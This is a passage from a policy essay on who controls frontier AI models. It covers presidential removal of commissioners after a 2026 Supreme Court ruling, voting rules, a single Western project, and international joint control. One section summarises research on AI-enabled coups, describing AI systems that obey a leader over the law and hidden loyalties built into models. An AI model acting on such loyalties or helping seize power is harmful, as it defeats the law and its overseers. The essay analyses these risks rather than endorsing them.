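For most of the last century, Congress could protect the members of a commission by giving them fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. The Court held that he could do so, because the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

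A commission that licensed frontier models would almost certainly exercise executive power too, so the president could fire its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's broad test, under which an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

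On the same day, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts wrote that the founders believed "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because the Court found that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case.

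An AI commission could not easily claim the same exception, which rests on the history of the country's first national banks. The Regulatory Review concludes the same about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because neither the importance nor the technical difficulty of the commission's work would protect its members under the Court's reasoning.

The White House had taken control of the nuclear commission even before the ruling. In 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and no president had fired a commissioner since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the White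 House had also begun reviewing all the commission's draft rules, given some of its authority to the Energy Department and replaced its chair. A president can therefore influence a commission's decisions without firing a majority of its members.

Congress has a better chance of protecting the independence of people who only test models. The Supreme Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A testing body that published its findings but could not block a release might qualify for protection. The weakness of OpenAI's proposed evaluator may be an advantage, because Congress probably could not give the same independence to a regulator with the veto that Anthropic wants. If independent testers found a model dangerous, the president's appointees could still allow its release, but they would have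 to do so publicly.

The ruling also weakens the plan for a state project that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed nine months earlier. Because the Board's votes would be binding, the government would argue that its members exercise executive power and that the president can therefore remove them at will. A Board that could only make recommendations would have a stronger claim to protection from removal, but it would have much less control over the project.

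Choosing the members would be difficult in any case. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had heard of them saw the risk very differently. So a president could appoint five well-qualified people and still largely decide in advance how they would vote.

Congress can still make a captured commission harder to use. The Congressional Research Service lists several methods, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority. If a law required four approvals from a five-member commission and the president fired two members who opposed a release, the other three could not approve it. The president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement, provided the law also ruled out temporary appointments. These voting rules would probably survive a lawsuit,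 because in earlier cases the Court struck down only the members' protection from firing and left the rest of the law in place.

A supermajority is much less useful against political blocking. Under the same four-vote rule, a president with two loyal appointees could hold back a disfavoured company's model indefinitely. Firing members could also halt all approvals. A former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, expects that new presidents may routinely remove the other party's commissioners. A law would have to specify what happens to models waiting for approval while the seats are empty. A president who empties the seats could block every pending model if the default is refusal, or let them all through if the default is approval. The June order has a similar gap, since nobody has said publicly what happens if officials and a developer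 still disagree after 30 days.

Congress should also be careful about handing over a power permanently. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill that took power away from the agencies, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to recover it. An expiry date in the original law would avoid that problem.

### How much power one project would have

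An official who decides which models exist also influences who has the most capable AI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if Western governments merged all their leading developers into a single project. It concludes that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The paper is a self-described rough research note, and its conclusion is very tentative.

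They argue that rival developers have the technical skill to notice each other's malpractice and a reason to expose it. Rivals also push each other to sell their best models, so the rest of society is not far behind any one of them. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

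The government could add internal checks, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or banning the project from political lobbying. But officials could drop these checks whenever they became inconvenient. Forethought had not seen a good plan for making a project obey its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a later Forethought report on AI-enabled coups (2025). Coups have always needed the help of many soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could replace them. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI systems that obey a leader instead of the law, hidden loyalties that developers build into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the strongest models. Merging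 the developers makes the last two dangers worse, because fewer independent experts could find a hidden loyalty and no rival would have a comparable model.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that could run much of a government or an army. The argument still matters for the design of a stop order, because a president who could forbid every model but one would gain nearly sole access to such AI without owning any developer.

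Supporters of a state project reply that private control also concentrates power. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that "random CEOs" should not command superintelligence and that the government would provide a sane chain of command. This is a fair point about the present, since voters can help remove a president but most have never heard of the two officers who decide which models Anthropic trains.

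*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also proposes a military model, something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command gives the president sole authority to order a launch, and only prevents officers from launching weapons without that order. A similar system for AI would protect the country from a rogue engineer or general, but not from misuse by the president.

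The authority could also go to a regulator, rather than to private executives or a single state project. Forethought objects to merging the developers into one project, and thinks it quite feasible to regulate the worst effects of a race between several of them. A regulator that can stop any developer's model still leaves the other developers in place, as long as it treats them all alike. Forethought accepts that power might end up in very few hands even with several developers, in which case merging them would add less danger.

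### Political favours and how to prevent them

Favouritism is a more ordinary risk than a coup. Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner points out that under the 2026 arrangement officials could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee was a "trusted partner" and the Democratic National Committee was not. One party would then have the newest models before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Conner adds that officials might quietly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

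Conner offers these as possibilities and gives no evidence that any of them has happened. But the list of GPT-5.6's first customers was not public, so outsiders could not have ruled out the first one.

Conner proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override as safeguards. These would apply whatever legal power officials used, so the government could not avoid them by calling a stop order an export control. Disclosure is the most important, since nobody can challenge a decision without knowing about it. The government could keep the details of a hacking technique secret and still publish who asked for early access, who received it and which official decided.

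A court could then compare how officials had treated similar companies. Such comparisons work best where the law sets a clear test. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is the most suitable area for compulsory review, because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are much more contested. But even a clear result can leave room for judgement, as the June dispute over Fable 5 showed.

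A congressional override is harder to design. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let one or both houses cancel an official's decision without the president's signature. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years. To override a decision now, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to overrule him.

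Congress could avoid having to override a veto by making restrictions expire unless it votes to continue them. The president would then need a majority in both houses to keep a model offline, instead of only a third of one house to sustain a veto. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could renew an order without asking Congress. An expiry rule would not undo wrongful releases, because a later vote cannot recall an open-weight model.

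### Three ways to divide the authority

The table shows three of the many ways the offices could share the decisions, all under laws that Congress has not passed. The version with a public veto is closest to the current bills. The licence version uses the voting rules from the example above, and the state project version adds a requirement for a private contractor's consent.

| Decision | Public veto | Licence | State project |
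|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large run | The developer, after telling CAISI | The developer and four of five commissioners | The project's director, four of five Board members and the contractor |
| Stop | The developer or the Commerce Secretary | The developer or any one commissioner | Any engineer, Board member or contractor's manager, or the president |
| Resume | The developer, once the Secretary lifts the order or it expires after 45 days | The developer and four of five commissioners | The same people as for a start |
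| Release | The developer, unless the Secretary objects within 30 days | The developer and four of five commissioners | The same people as for a start; the president then publishes who will get access |
| Outside check | A court can review every order and objection | After 45 days, the commission needs a judge's approval to keep refusing | Congress sees every safety case and controls the budget |

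The public veto is the cheapest to set up, and it keeps several developers in competition. But it would give the government no decision before training and internal use, where OpenAI's models did their damage in July. If Commerce had too few testers, dangerous models would be released when the 30 days ended. The president could also pressure the Secretary to object to one company's models and ignore another's, so Conner's disclosure rules are more necessary for this version than for the others.

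The licence protects best against a dangerous release, if the commissioners have test results from more than one team. Developers would have to move more slowly, and two empty seats would halt all approvals. The judge's role is to stop the president from blocking a company by leaving seats empty or appointing two loyal members. But a judge who knew little about AI might allow the release of a dangerous model because the commission had explained its decision badly. Voters would also struggle to know whom to blame, as Hamilton predicted.

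The state project gives officials control over training and internal use from the first day. The public would lose the scrutiny that rival developers provide, and much of its access to the best models if the president chose not to release them. The president could fire Board members who refused to approve a run, so this version also requires the consent of the contractor, whose managers the president cannot fire. But the government can cancel the company's contract, so the managers might give way, as Morton Thiokol's did over the Challenger launch. Congress could make a refusal more credible by guaranteeing the contractor's payments for a year or two afterward.

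## Joint control by several governments

These arrangements all leave the decision within one country. Foreign governments would have no vote on a model that might break into their banks or hospitals, so some researchers want several governments to decide together.

Under joint ownership, several states pay for a project and agree on what it trains and releases. An inspection agreement is much weaker because each country's officials or companies still make the decisions, and foreign inspectors only check that they follow common rules. The inspectors can report a forbidden training run but cannot halt it. In a mutual halt, each government orders its own developers to stop on condition that the others do the same. No government gains power over another's computers, so the halt lasts only while each is willing to continue it and can check that the others have stopped.

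### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. Only two would make decisions about individual models.

| Institution | Say over a training run | Say over a release |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Eventually approve or refuse each large private run | Eventually approve or refuse high-risk models |
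| International AI Agency | None; it sets standards and inspects | None |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Can deny a country the chips for future runs | None |
| US-led allied project | The US government decides after consulting its allies | Same |

The International AI Agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield expects the AI agency to start with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and to reach data centre inspections much later. The IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its model terms for inspections. Belfield also thinks China would probably not be a member.

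Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that broke them. This could work because chips go out of date quickly, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. The export ban would do little to stop a training run on chips the country already had.

Belfield mentions one way for several governments to decide jointly whether a run can start. Manufacturers could build chips that start a large job only after every party has approved it cryptographically, so each party would have a veto. No such chips are ready for use.

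The allied project would train frontier models itself. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States and its allies shared the cost and Lockheed Martin led the work. Allies would share ownership of the AI project but have very little control over it. They would have no formal vote, though they could object, or leave and take their money and perhaps their chip-making equipment with them. Private developers would gradually join because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project.

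Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing, and concedes that the case for all four institutions is far weaker if algorithms improve enough to change that. This has happened to some extent, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Belfield's regulators would use. Regulators could lower the threshold, but more companies and countries can afford smaller runs, and it is harder to keep chips from all of them. Developers still need a great many chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a chip embargo would hurt them even if it could not prevent every dangerous run.

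### A partnership of middle-sized powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, proposes a project without the United States or China. The project is for "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. The researchers warned that a country relying on American or Chinese models could lose access to them, as Anthropic's foreign customers did seven months later when Fable 5 went offline.

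Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff. All members might receive the same licence to some of the project's work, while a member's rights to other work might grow with its contribution. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally and give members access, publish the weights, or combine these methods. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration.

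Member governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it. The blueprint has no voting rule, so it leaves open whether one government could stop a training run, or whether a majority could release a model that the others thought dangerous. The group wanted the founders to make such choices, but these are the choices members would be most likely to disagree on.

The members would also need many more chips. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The $1 billion run imagined earlier for a state project would use about 208,000 H100s for 100 days. On 79,000, it would take about 264 days and leave none for other work. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If they open on time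 and their chips are about as fast as an H100, they could together finish the same run in about six weeks.

Most of those chips would come from American companies. The US government could therefore obstruct the partnership's later runs by restricting exports, but it could not easily stop a run on chips already delivered. Abecassis and colleagues accept this dependence for now and recommend investing in chip-making too.

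They are more optimistic about recruiting staff, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies years ago. A new public project would have to persuade them to come back.

### Intelsat and its votes

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is the best precedent for joint ownership with real votes. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964. Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent.

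For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so if those three sided with the United States, the European members could delay a launch for two months but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. New terms in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

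Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this into a draft treaty. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the models. Members would promise not to train any model outside the project using more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission, so the treaty combines joint ownership with a licensing system.

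The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that refrain from frontier training, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, including when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need a two-thirds majority.

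### Who could start, block or release a model

Starting a training run is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough. With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States could then start or block a run even if every other member disagreed.

The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to release a model. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together would just succeed, with 67 per cent. If the eight had equal shares and one of them refused, the total would fall to 65.1 per cent, and the United States would need votes from countries that joined later. The United States could always block a release, because everybody else together has only 48 per cent.

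The table shows how these powers change with the largest member's share of the votes, if the other members all vote against it.

| Largest member's votes | Start a run alone? | Block a run? | Release a model alone? | Block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 52% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 30% | No | No | No | No |

If the largest member held 40 per cent of the vote, Intelsat's cap after 1973, the other members could start a training run against its wishes but could not release the model. They could outvote it on both decisions only if its share were below one-third.

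The first row matters because of a gap in the treaty. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent on sale, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could release a model alone. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders, meaning six of the nine governments, must also agree to any major decision. The draft treaty omits this second safeguard, and America's allies would be unwise to sign without it.

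The treaty also does not define "deploy". If the word covered only use outside the project, the United States could approve internal use of a new model with its simple majority.

In addition to votes, Forethought would put kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of every founding country access to them. Forethought does not specify whether one government could use the switches alone, or how many would have to agree to a restart. If one government were enough, New Zealand could halt a run that the United States had voted to start. Half of the computing would be in the United States, where the US government could physically prevent others from using the switches there.

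The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers normally need the decrypted weights to run a model.

### Leaving, cheating, delay and leaks

A government might leave the project once it had the model it wanted. A departure by the United States would be the most dangerous, because it would have the most computers. Forethought designed the kill switches and divided model weights mainly for that case. Smaller members would have less reason to leave, since they would lose their share of the profits and their right to buy frontier chips.

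Belfield thinks the right to leave is useful because it would force the United States to listen to allies whose factories and money it needed. But the threat to leave has limits, because the East Asian allies, which make many of the chips, depend on American protection against China, as Belfield admits. No one has a convincing answer, either, for the case in which one member becomes so powerful that it no longer needs the others, and Forethought's 2025 report lists enforcement in that case as an open question.

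A member could also stay in the project and secretly train a model at home. Belfield replies that a joint project would have to tell its members when each run would happen and how much computing it would use, and that governments paying for an enormous shared cluster would struggle to hide a second one of similar size. This is a good answer for the largest runs, but it is less convincing for a much smaller run that uses better methods learned from the joint project. Forethought's limit of 10^27 operations would not cover such a run unless the project lowered the limit as methods improved.

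Joint projects also have a reputation for slow decisions. The F-35 programme, which Belfield takes as a model, is notorious for delays and overspending. To avoid deadlock, Belfield would let the United States decide, Forethought would use a simple majority for most decisions, and Abecassis and colleagues would leave daily decisions to the managers. In each case, the members give up some control over how models are made in exchange for faster decisions. Slowness is more of a problem for an emergency stop than for a release, which the proposers want several governments to agree to first.

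Governments would also need time to set up the project. Intelsat's founders signed their agreement two years after Congress passed the law that began the process, which was fast for a treaty but would be slow for AI. They moved quickly by negotiating in a small group and promising to revise the terms later. The Europeans accepted American control at first because they expected to be stronger when the talks reopened. Allies should be more reluctant to make that bargain over AI, because the early decisions may matter most.

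The last objection is that adding members adds people who could leak the weights or methods. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. One reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading might be impossible in a multinational project, and that this alone could rule out such a project. Belfield points out that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and he proposes keeping the computers on American soil under American guard. Forethought's 2025 report suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. Both proposals reduce the risk of leaks by making the project less equal, and keeping all the computers in the United States would also make it easier for the US government to take over.

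Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, including well-regulated private companies, although its 2024 paper leaned against a single Western project. Dividing power among governments partly addresses the earlier paper's concern about concentrated power, but the public would still lose the scrutiny that rival developers provide.

### What governments have agreed so far

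No government has adopted any of these plans. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Its first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Two weeks later, President Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

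The signatories of the Paris Call, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies promise to have ways of shutting their models down, but the Call gives no government the power to order a shutdown. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China, the two governments with the most frontier developers under their authority, was among the first signatories.

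On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks, and that companies had to be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His proposal resembles an early stage of Belfield's international agency, but he did not ask for a power to stop models. He will not lead the talks on the framework as Secretary-General, because his term ends in December.

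Two leaders suggested stronger measures at the same summit, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted to make it a condition of buying them. Either measure would let a government keep a model out of its own country, as the European Commission already can in the EU, but would not let it stop the model's development.

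The next negotiations may take place at the G20, a smaller forum than the UN. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so a G20 agreement could cover most frontier developers. Under common standards, however, each government would still decide whether to stop its own developers.
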